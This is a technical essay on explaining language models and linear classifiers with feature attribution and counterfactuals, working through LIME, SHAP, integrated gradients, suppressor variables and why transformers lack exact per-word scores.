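# Explaining language models and simple models with feature attribution and counterfactuals: faithfulness and human understanding

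## What is being explained, and how explanations are judged

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanation are two ways of explaining why a machine learning model gave a particular answer to an input. A feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or a column in a table, a score for its effect on the answer. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed input for which the model gives a different answer. Both belong to explainable AI, which aims to make models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) surveys the field. Post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained, and local methods explain a single prediction. Most of the methods below are both post-hoc and local.

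### Two kinds of model

Take a one-sentence film review, "The plot was not good", and a model that has to label it positive or negative.

A simple, or classical, model usually starts by counting words, and at that point it loses their order. Logistic regression then multiplies each count by a weight learned in training and adds up the products:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_0 + k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n$$

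Here $p$ is the probability that the review is positive, $x_i$ is the count of word $i$, $k_i$ is its weight and $a_0$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression is a plain sum. Suppose the trained weights are 1.2 for "good", −0.5 for "not", −0.1 for "plot" and zero for the other words, with a constant of 0.1. The sum is 0.7, a probability of about 0.67, so the model wrongly labels the review positive. "Not" lowers the log-odds by 0.5 wherever it appears, so it can't reverse the effect of "good" unless the designer also counts pairs of words and gives "not good" its own weight.

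A model like this is additive, meaning its output is the sum of one separate contribution per feature. Generalized additive models keep the sum but replace each product $k_ix_i$ with a curve $f_i(x_i)$, so a feature's contribution can rise and then fall as the feature's value increases. Some classical models are not additive. Boosted decision trees add up the outputs of many small trees, but a single tree may check a person's age and then their income, so the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another.

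A transformer, the neural network design behind BERT and today's large language models, handles the sentence differently. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation. Each layer computes a set of weights for each token and uses them to mix the other tokens' representations into that token's own. These weights depend on which tokens are present. After one layer, the representation of "good" already includes information from "not", and the standard version of BERT has twelve layers. Models that generate text mix in only earlier tokens. A final step turns one of the resulting representations into a label or a next word. The model has no fixed weight for "good" that a person could look up.

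### How attribution methods compute their scores

Attribution methods need the model's output as a number. For a classifier, this is normally the probability or log-odds of a label. For a language model that writes text, the researcher has to choose the number, such as the probability of the answer the model gave.

A toy model from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) helps show how the methods differ. It outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The input is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and an absent feature counts as 0. The output is 1, and removing either feature lowers it to 0. The model behaves like a text classifier that reacts only when two words occur together.

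In **leave-one-out**, the simplest method, you remove one feature, run the model again and record the change. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called this erasure and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Scores can be negative, as when deleting "skip" from the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" improved their network's prediction. They scored words against the correct label, but to explain a model's answer, right or wrong, you would measure the probability of that answer instead.

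In the toy model, leave-one-out gives both features a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 when the output is only 1. Scores can also be too low. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and either word alone is enough for the prediction, removing one changes little, so both get a score near zero.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many words at once, many times over. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text roughly as follows. Make several thousand copies of the input, deleting a random number of randomly chosen words from each. Run the model on every copy. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Then fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the original model's output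 from the presence or absence of each word, by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output on a copy and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy kept. The fit may use at most $K$ words, because nobody can take in hundreds of weights. The weights of $g$ are the scores.

The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, here near a single input. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the complex model's on perturbed inputs. The toy model's input has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best-fitting surrogate has a constant of −1/4 and a weight of 1/2 for each feature, so it gives 3/4 for the full input, where the toy model gives 1. Giving the full input more weight in the fit shrinks that gap but doesn't close it.

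A LIME explanation also depends on the chosen distance, width $\sigma$ and number of copies, and on the random draw. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies count for little. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

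**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the features. If $N$ is the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

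The bracketed term is the change from adding feature $i$ to a group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the average effect of adding the feature, taken over all orderings. In the toy model, whichever feature comes second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in half the orderings, so each gets a score of 1/2.

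**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features, averaged over the values that the others might take. They also prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with a certain set of properties. One is local accuracy, which means that the scores plus a constant must equal the model's output, exactly what the LIME fit above failed to do. Another is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or as much, in every combination, its score must not fall. The exact sum is expensive, since the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, runs the LIME regression with a different weighting, one under which the fitted weights are the Shapley values:

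$$\pi_{x'}(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

with $|z'|$ the number of features kept. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty input and the full input, and this forces the surrogate to be exact at both.

The proof that Shapley values are unique holds only for a given way of representing an absent feature. For text, one can delete the word, replace it with a blank token, or average over other words that could appear there. Each method produces its own set of Shapley values, and the proof gives no basis for choosing among them.

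**Integrated gradients** uses the inside of the network instead of deleting words. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes very slightly. It would make a natural score by itself, except that networks have flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline $x'$, move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and add up the gradients along the way:

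$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be an all-zero representation, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers that represent it. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees because their output jumps between constant levels.

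On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) in the toy model, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. Shapley values split the credit evenly. Both methods describe the same function, but they define "importance" differently. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class with certain properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms. These results would not help a user with a two-word interaction decide which answer to believe.

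### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual avoids the problem of dividing credit because it doesn't assign scores to features. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example. A bank's model turns down a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a statement that a model returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned $p'$ if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. They were writing about European data protection law, and wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without the company having to disclose how its model works.

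A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's answer, and minimal if no smaller change would do so. Suppose a classifier labels "The plot was good" positive. Replacing "good" with "dreadful" is valid if the label flips. Rewriting the whole sentence as a complaint may also flip the label, but is far from minimal. Validity depends only on the model, so if replacing "plot" with "story" flips the label, that is a valid counterfactual even if the flip makes little sense to a reader, and it may be especially informative.

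Anyone who can run the model can check validity with one run. Minimality is harder to check because it requires a measure of distance, and philosophers who write about the closest possible world have never agreed on one. For text, the measure might be the number of words changed or the change in meaning. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice to the application and add that the closest change is not always the most helpful. A loan applicant gains nothing from hearing about a variable he cannot change, and several different counterfactuals may be more useful than one. Even a valid and minimal counterfactual identifies only one change that matters and gives no information about the rest of the input.

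### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Calling an explanation good can mean several things, and papers have often not distinguished between them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two of these meanings. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

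Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with an invented system that colours words according to their supposed importance. The system colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users accept answers when sensible words are coloured and grow suspicious when commas are, so the system helps them make better decisions. Yet the colours never accurately describe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that success at a task shows only that plausibility and the model's accuracy are correlated. They also conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise a true explanation would already understand the model.

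An explanation can also look implausible but be right about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine on word counts to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which look like noise. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so there is good reason to think the explanation was right about the model.

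Researchers cannot directly observe what a model relied on, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Most often, they delete either the words with the highest scores (comprehensiveness) or all the other words (sufficiency) and record how the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because every explanation simplifies and so every method will fail on some input. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

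Simulatability is the third standard: how much better someone predicts the model's answers after seeing its explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measure it in two ways. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output on an edited version of that input. The details of such a test matter a good deal. A LIME explanation displays the predicted probability, so anyone asked to predict the output of the very example it explains can simply read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on separate inputs or edited ones, measured their accuracy before they saw any explanation, and balanced the data between the model's right and wrong answers so that guessing the true label would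 not pay. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use the same before-and-after difference for language models, with another language model in place of the human predictor:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

A test of this kind would probably expose the random colouring, because randomly chosen words don't help predict what happens when the text changes. It would not expose every unfaithful explanation, since a wrong account of a model can still lead to correct predictions. A perfectly faithful explanation can also score badly. For example, a complete list of the weights in a classifier with 50,000 words is accurate, but almost nobody could use it to make predictions.

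Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Copenhagen, 2026), treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate standards. Utility is whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal, and simulatability is one part of it. Researchers rarely check more than one of the three standards. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. The figures are approximate, since the model agreed with the authors on 88% of 25 spot checks, but the gap is too wide for such errors to matter.

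### The model, the method and the length of the input

Over the past decade, researchers have applied these methods to simple models and to transformers. Nine of these cases can be compared by asking whether the explanation is true of the model and whether people can use it.

The cases differ in both the model and the method. An additive model has a correct score for each feature to compare an explanation with, but a transformer does not. Changing the method can also change the scores while the model stays the same, as we saw with the toy model.

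Input length also affects explanations, though this is easier to overlook. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 possible subsets of words, so 5,000 LIME samples can cover most of them. A 200-word review has about 10<sup>60</sup> subsets, and 5,000 samples cover practically none. A longer text also gives a person more scores to read. Researchers can avoid this by scoring whole sentences instead of words, but then the explanation no longer shows which word in a sentence made the difference.

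## A linear word-count classifier, where the scores can be exact

Suppose a logistic regression sorts film reviews into positive and negative by counting words. Its constant is 0, and training has given it a weight of 2.0 for "great", −1.5 for "boring", 0.2 for "plot" and 0 for "cast". For the review "Great cast, boring plot", the log-odds are

$$2.0 + 0 - 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$$

This is a probability of 0.67, so the model labels the review positive.

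Deleting "great" lowers the log-odds to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21, which flips the label, so "cast, boring plot" is a valid counterfactual. It is also minimal if distance means the number of words inserted or deleted, since no edit is smaller than one word. Adding a second "boring" also flips the label with one edit, taking the log-odds to −0.8. Deleting "cast", "boring" or "plot" instead leaves the review positive.

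In this model, the weights determine the effect of every edit. An edit flips the label if it lowers the sum by more than 0.7, and anyone with the list of weights can work out which edits do that without running the model, though whether people manage it in practice needs to be tested. The log-odds also add up when two texts are joined. "Great cast" has log-odds of 2.0, "boring plot" has −1.3, and the whole review has their sum, 0.7. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) show that log-odds add up in this way for a naive Bayes classifier trained on film reviews, but not for a BERT model trained on the same reviews.

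### Why the attribution methods agree here

Leave-one-out here scores each word as the log-odds for the full text minus the log-odds with that word deleted. Deleting a word removes its term $k_ix_i$ from the sum and doesn't change the other terms. The scores equal the weights, which are 2.0 for "great", −1.5 for "boring", 0.2 for "plot" and 0 for "cast".

For Shapley values, the output when only the words in a group $S$ are present is $v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} k_jx_j$. Adding word $i$ to any group changes it by

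$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = k_ix_i$$

The change is the same for every $S$, so averaging over all orderings leaves it unchanged and $\phi_i = k_ix_i$. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same answer, because the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $k_i$ at every point on the path. LIME does too if it fits the log-odds and can use all four words. The log-odds are a sum of one number per word, so the surrogate can match them exactly on every copy, and the width $\sigma$ doesn't affect the scores. The methods gave different scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ because its two features interact, but this classifier has no interactions between features.

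Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turn this agreement into a test. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the black box's outputs on perturbed inputs, and differ only in how they perturb the input and which error they minimise. Their test, model recovery, requires that if the black box is itself linear, some setting of the method's perturbations returns that same linear model. They also prove that a linear explanation of a non-linear model can't be accurate everywhere. However well it fits one neighbourhood of inputs, there is another where its error is at least as large as the distance from the model to the nearest linear one. For a linear model that distance is zero, so one explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood.

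Whether a method recovers a linear model depends on the type of input. For continuous inputs, plain gradients return the weights $k_i$, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out and integrated gradients return $k_ix_i$, the weight times the input. Han and colleagues confirmed this on 100 test cases with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 columns of World Health Organization data. They count only $k_i$ as recovering the model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both as natural answers, with $k_i$ as a global attribution that describes the model and $k_ix_i$ as a local one that describes its output on one input. For binary inputs, such as whether a word is present, the deletion methods recover the model.

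Word counts are neither continuous nor binary, and Han and colleagues find that none of the eight methods is guaranteed to recover the model for general discrete inputs. Suppose a review contains "great" twice, and a method that deletes both gives the word a score of 4.0. The model could be adding 2.0 for each "great" or 4.0 if the word appears at all. Removing only one "great" would lower the model's output by 2.0 in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second.

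The scores are exact, but a reader can safely extend them to other reviews only if she also knows that the model is linear in the counts. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that local scores give no definite information about a decision function unless one also assumes that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. With a logistic regression on word counts, the reader doesn't have to assume that the function is simple, because she can see it from the formula.

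The choice of baseline also changes the scores. Lundberg and Lee average over the values an absent feature might take, instead of setting the feature to zero. If the features are independent, the score of word $i$ becomes $k_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the word's average count. If "great" occurs 0.3 times per review on average, it scores 1.4 in "Great cast, boring plot" and −0.6 in a review that doesn't contain it. These scores are also exact, but they add up to the difference from an average review instead of an empty one.

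### What LIME provably does on text

The LIME result above assumed a perfect fit. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), Mardaoui and Garreau studied the LIME software people use in practice. By default, the software makes 5,000 copies of a text, and when it deletes a word from a copy, it deletes every occurrence.

They prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, so the randomness in LIME is sampling noise that more copies can reduce. The guarantee is weak for long texts because the number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, which they acknowledge becomes unreasonably large. In practice, the coefficients from the default 5,000 copies matched their formulas well on reviews with 29 and 35 distinct words.

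They also prove that LIME explanations are linear in the model, meaning that the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. If a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. Together, these results imply that for a linear model on raw counts, LIME gives each word the coefficient $k_ix_i$. Linearity also helps with random forests, which average many trees, because one can study each tree's explanation separately. For small trees that test for the presence of words, they show that LIME gives large coefficients to the words the tree tests and near-zero coefficients to the rest.

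For a classifier, the LIME software fits the probability, not the log-odds, so the proof for linear models doesn't apply to a logistic regression unless the user passes in the log-odds. There is also no principled way to set the width $\sigma$. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

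### The nearest counterfactual

When the features are continuous, such as income or blood pressure, a linear model has a formula for its nearest counterfactual. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that a logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 separates the two labels with a flat boundary, the set of points where the log-odds are zero. The nearest point on a flat boundary lies straight across from the input. If $L(x)$ is the log-odds of the input and distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, the nearest point is

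$$x_i^{*} = x_i - \frac{L(x)}{\sum_j k_j^2}\,k_i$$

This point has a probability of exactly 0.5, so a counterfactual has to go slightly past it. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) avoids this by counting points on the boundary as already flipped.

The squared weights add up to 6.29, and 0.7 divided by 6.29 is 0.111. If the counts in "Great cast, boring plot" could take any value, the formula would lower "great" from 1 to 0.78, raise "boring" from 1 to 1.17, lower "plot" from 1 to 0.98 and leave "cast" unchanged, for a distance of 0.28. But word counts are whole numbers, so the nearest possible changes are at a distance of 1. Exactly two of these flip the label, deleting "great" and adding another "boring", and they are the counterfactuals we started with.

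The formula changes every feature with a nonzero weight, however small, so a loan applicant would have to adjust everything a little. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature with the largest weight, here "great", by 0.35. The units also matter, because recording income in thousands of pounds rather than pounds changes its weight and so its share of the adjustment. Even for a model this simple, the nearest counterfactual depends on the choice of distance, which the model doesn't determine.

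Wachter and colleagues search for a counterfactual by trading the size of the change against how close the output gets to a target score. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) works out what that search finds for a linear model. With a target score $s$ and a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the change, feature $i$ moves by

$$\frac{s - L(x)}{\lambda + \sum_j k_j^2}\,k_i$$

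With $s = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$ this is the formula above. With $\lambda = 1$ the search stops early, at log-odds of 0.096 in our example, so the review is still positive. A smaller penalty brings the result closer to the boundary but never across it, so the user has to aim for a score far enough below zero to get a valid counterfactual. The same paper compares this result with DeepFool, a method for finding the smallest change that makes a classifier misclassify an image. Wachter and colleagues had already called DeepFool's result "a counterfactual by a different name".

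### Probabilities flatten the scores

So far the scores have been on the log-odds scale. Most people want to know about the probability, and on that scale the methods stop agreeing even for this model:

| Word | Weight (log-odds) | Leave-one-out (probability) | Shapley value (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| boring | −1.5 | −0.23 | −0.28 |
| plot | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
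| cast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The classifier gives an empty review a probability of 0.5 and this one 0.67, so the words together raise the probability by 0.17. The Shapley values sum to 0.17, but the leave-one-out scores don't.

If "great" appears in a long, enthusiastic review with log-odds of 5, deleting it lowers the log-odds to 3, because its weight is 2.0. But the probability only falls from 0.993 to 0.953, whereas the same deletion in the short review lowered it from 0.67 to 0.21. The curve that turns log-odds into probability is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so once a text contains plenty of evidence, no single word appears to matter much. This effect is called saturation, and it occurs even in this simple model, whose weight for "great" is the same in both reviews.

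Saturation also distorts the comparison between words. In the long review, deleting a word with a weight of −2.0 would raise the probability from 0.993 to 0.999. Words with weights of 2.0 and −2.0 therefore get leave-one-out scores of 0.041 and −0.006. This sevenfold difference in size comes entirely from the shape of the probability curve. Someone looking for evidence against a confident prediction would wrongly conclude there was almost none.

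A word's log-odds score, unlike its effect on the probability, stays the same from review to review. Each "great" multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 7.4, whatever else the review says. I'd still be wary of saying that log-odds are the right scale for everything. A bank customer cares about the probability, and a change from 0.993 to 0.953 may well make no difference to anyone.

### Length normalisation

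In practice, word-count classifiers usually replace raw counts with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to words that are frequent in the document and rare in the collection. These classifiers still perform fairly well. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report in *From TF-IDF to Transformers* that a linear support vector machine on TF-IDF features classified 89.6% of IMDb film reviews correctly and a logistic regression 88.9%, against 93.0% for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT.

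In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the value of word $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_l m_l^2v_l^2}}, \qquad v_j = \log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

where $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $N_j$ the number that contain the word. The square root scales every document to the same length, so that a long review doesn't get extreme values just for being long. It also means that each word's value depends on all the other words.

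If the four words of our review are equally common in the collection, each has a value of 0.5, and with the same weights as before the log-odds are 0.35. Deleting "cast" raises the other three values to 0.58 and the log-odds to 0.40, so leave-one-out gives "cast" a score of −0.05 even though its weight is zero. It gives "great" 1.10 and "boring" −0.92, whereas weight times value is 1.00 for "great" and −0.75 for "boring".

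Which of these numbers is exact depends on what counts as a feature. Shanto and colleagues report that the SHAP values of their linear support vector machine are TF-IDF value times coefficient, which is exact if the features are the TF-IDF values. But setting one TF-IDF value to zero and leaving the others unchanged describes a document that can't exist, because the vector no longer has the right length. For someone deciding which word to delete, the leave-one-out scores of 1.10 and −0.92 are the accurate ones.

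LIME also works by deleting words, so normalisation affects it too. Mardaoui and Garreau find that for a linear model on these features, LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly 1.36 times the product of the word's weight and its TF-IDF value. The factor is above 1 because most of LIME's copies are much shorter than the original, and the remaining words count for more in a shorter text. A constant factor doesn't change the ranking of the words. But the approximation assumes a very large kernel width and a text in which no single word makes up much of the total, so it fits a four-word review poorly and a long one better. Deleting one of 200 equally rare words raises the other values by only 0.25%, so with length normalisation the longer review is easier to explain.

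### Words that matter to the model and not to the label

Even with raw counts and log-odds, a correct weight can mislead. Suppose the training data include many reviews of *The Great Gatsby*, half of them positive and half negative. Every mention of the title adds one to the count of "great" without being praise. The best linear model corrects for this by giving "Gatsby" a weight of −2.0, which cancels the weight of "great" in the title. "Gatsby" therefore has a weight as large in magnitude as that of "great", although the word on its own doesn't help predict whether a review is positive.

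Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. One feature is signal plus distraction, $x_1 = s + d$, the other is the distraction alone, $x_2 = d$, and the model recovers the signal by subtracting, $x_1 - x_2$. According to *cc-Shapley* (2026), this is a form of what causal researchers call collider bias. Here, the count of "great" has two causes, praise and the title. "Gatsby" alone doesn't help to predict the label, but among reviews that contain "great" exactly once, a mention of "Gatsby" suggests that the "great" wasn't praise.

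Haufe and co-authors warned in 2014 that the weights of linear models mislead in this way. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then worked out the scores that common methods assign in a problem with two features, where $x_1$ is the label plus noise and $x_2$ is noise that correlates with it. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give credit to $x_2$. The ratio of the two weights in the best classifier is

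$$\frac{k_2}{k_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

with $c$ the correlation between the two noises and $s_1$, $s_2$ their standard deviations. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the feature that carries the information. Part of this is a matter of units. With $c = 0.9$, $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 1$, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large, but the typical sizes of the two contributions are 2.7 and 3.2. The suppressor still looks almost as important as the real signal.

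The problem with counterfactuals is easier to see. "The Great Gatsby has a boring plot" gets log-odds of −1.3, the same as "boring plot" alone. Deleting "Gatsby" raises the log-odds to 0.7. This single edit is a valid counterfactual, but it can lead readers to think that the reviewer, or the model, is biased against the film.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that most attribution methods can't serve the purposes people want them for. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which says that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. They also criticize "interpretable" models, such as linear and generalized additive models, and tests that delete a word and check whether the prediction gets worse. Deleting "Gatsby" makes the predictions worse, so a method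 that highlights it passes such a test.

This last complaint seems to me to confuse what the model relied on with what is true of film reviews. If faithfulness means reflecting what the model relied on, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, then a high score for "Gatsby" is faithful, because the model uses the word and its output changes without it. Haufe and colleagues are right that the score is useless or even misleading as evidence about film reviews. Their preferred alternative for linear models, the activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It gives "Gatsby" zero, because the model's output doesn't vary with mentions of the film in the training data. But a user who took that zero as a description of the model would be surprised to see the log-odds jump by 2.0 when he deleted the word. Neither score can replace the other, and computing the activation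 pattern requires the training data as well as the model.

Preparing the data differently doesn't reliably remove the problem. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests transformations that make the features uncorrelated before training. After sphering, a standard transformation of this kind, the suppressor still has a non-zero weight in the best linear model. In the two-feature problem, only partial regression removes its influence. Using fewer features isn't a guaranteed fix either, since a suppressor can be among those that remain.

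It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls the effect hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the label. I invented the *Gatsby* reviews, but their structure is ordinary enough. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading and gives it a nonzero weight.

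They also describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be marking women down, or the weight may be correcting for another feature that depends on sex. An auditor with the coefficients can calculate exactly how much the attribute adds to or subtracts from each applicant's score, but to tell which explanation is right, she needs to know how the training data were produced.

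## Why a transformer has no exact score for each word

Unlike a logistic regression, a transformer has no fixed weight per word. A large network could still behave as if it added up one number per word, and methods such as LIME and SHAP could then recover those numbers as exact scores. Leemann and colleagues prove that a slightly simplified transformer can't behave this way unless its output is constant or depends only on the first word.

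### The repetition argument

The proof relies on the fact that attention weights always sum to 1. Take a transformer with one layer that classifies a review from the representation of one of its tokens. For each token $j$, the layer computes a list of numbers $u_j$ and an attention score $e_j$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

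$$a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_m \exp(e_m)}$$

The layer takes the weighted average $\sum_j a_ju_j$ and adds it to the classifying token's representation. The rest of the model turns the result into log-odds.

Suppose the text is "great" repeated $k$ times. Every copy has the same $u$ and the same attention score, so every weight is $1/k$ and the average is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,u = u$$

The result doesn't depend on $k$, the number of copies. The classifying token is also "great", so its own representation doesn't depend on $k$ either. Everything after attention is a fixed calculation, so "great" and "great great great" get exactly the same log-odds. An additive model with a constant $b$ and a weight $w$ for "great" gives $k$ copies a score of $b + kw$, which is the same for every $k$ only if $w = 0$. The same argument works for any word, so every weight has to be zero.

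Leemann and colleagues also cover additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. Going from $j-1$ to $j$ copies of "great" adds the word's weight at position $j$ but leaves the transformer's output unchanged, so that weight must be zero at every position after the first. Adding layers doesn't change this. After the first layer all the tokens still have identical representations, whatever the length of the text, so the same argument applies to the next layer. It also applies to models such as GPT-2, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because the last token still averages identical vectors.

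The loss of information extends beyond repeated words. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that if a transformer has no information about position and every token can attend to every other, attention preserves only the proportions of the different tokens in a sequence. Such a transformer can't distinguish "10" from "1100". It would give a review pasted in twice the same log-odds as the original, whereas a logistic regression on raw counts would double the sum of the word scores.

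Some simple models fail this test too. In a text that contains only "great", length normalisation scales the word's TF-IDF value to 1 however often it occurs, so a linear classifier on these features also gives a constant output. But the classifier's scaling factor comes from a short formula, whereas each word's share of the average in a transformer depends on learned attention scores, and the averaging is repeated in every layer.

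### What the proof leaves out

Unlike real transformers, the transformer in the proof has no information about word order. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's representation, so the second "great" has a different $u$ from the first and the proof no longer applies.

Many newer models, including the Llama family, use rotary encoding, which makes the attention scores depend on position. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives the same argument about repeated tokens but treats rotary encoding as an exception, because it makes each position unique. The argument seems to apply to rotary encoding too. Rotary encoding changes the weights $a_j$ but not the vectors $u_j$, and when those vectors are identical, any weights that sum to 1 give the same average.

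A more serious gap involves the start marker, a special token that BERT and most language models place before the text. Leemann and colleagues treat it as an ordinary token. But a marker followed by several copies of "great" is not a sequence of identical tokens. The marker's share of the attention can shrink as the text grows, so a model can use that share to count the copies.

*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) gives a construction of this kind, and a small extension covers word scores. If attention spreads evenly over the marker and the $n$ words, one number in the average can hold the sum of the word weights divided by $n+1$, and another can hold $1/(n+1)$. For "Great cast, boring plot", with weights that sum to 0.7, these are 0.14 and 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.7, the output of the linear model. The layer that follows attention can't divide exactly in general, but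 a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many inputs, and a wide enough layer could get them all right.

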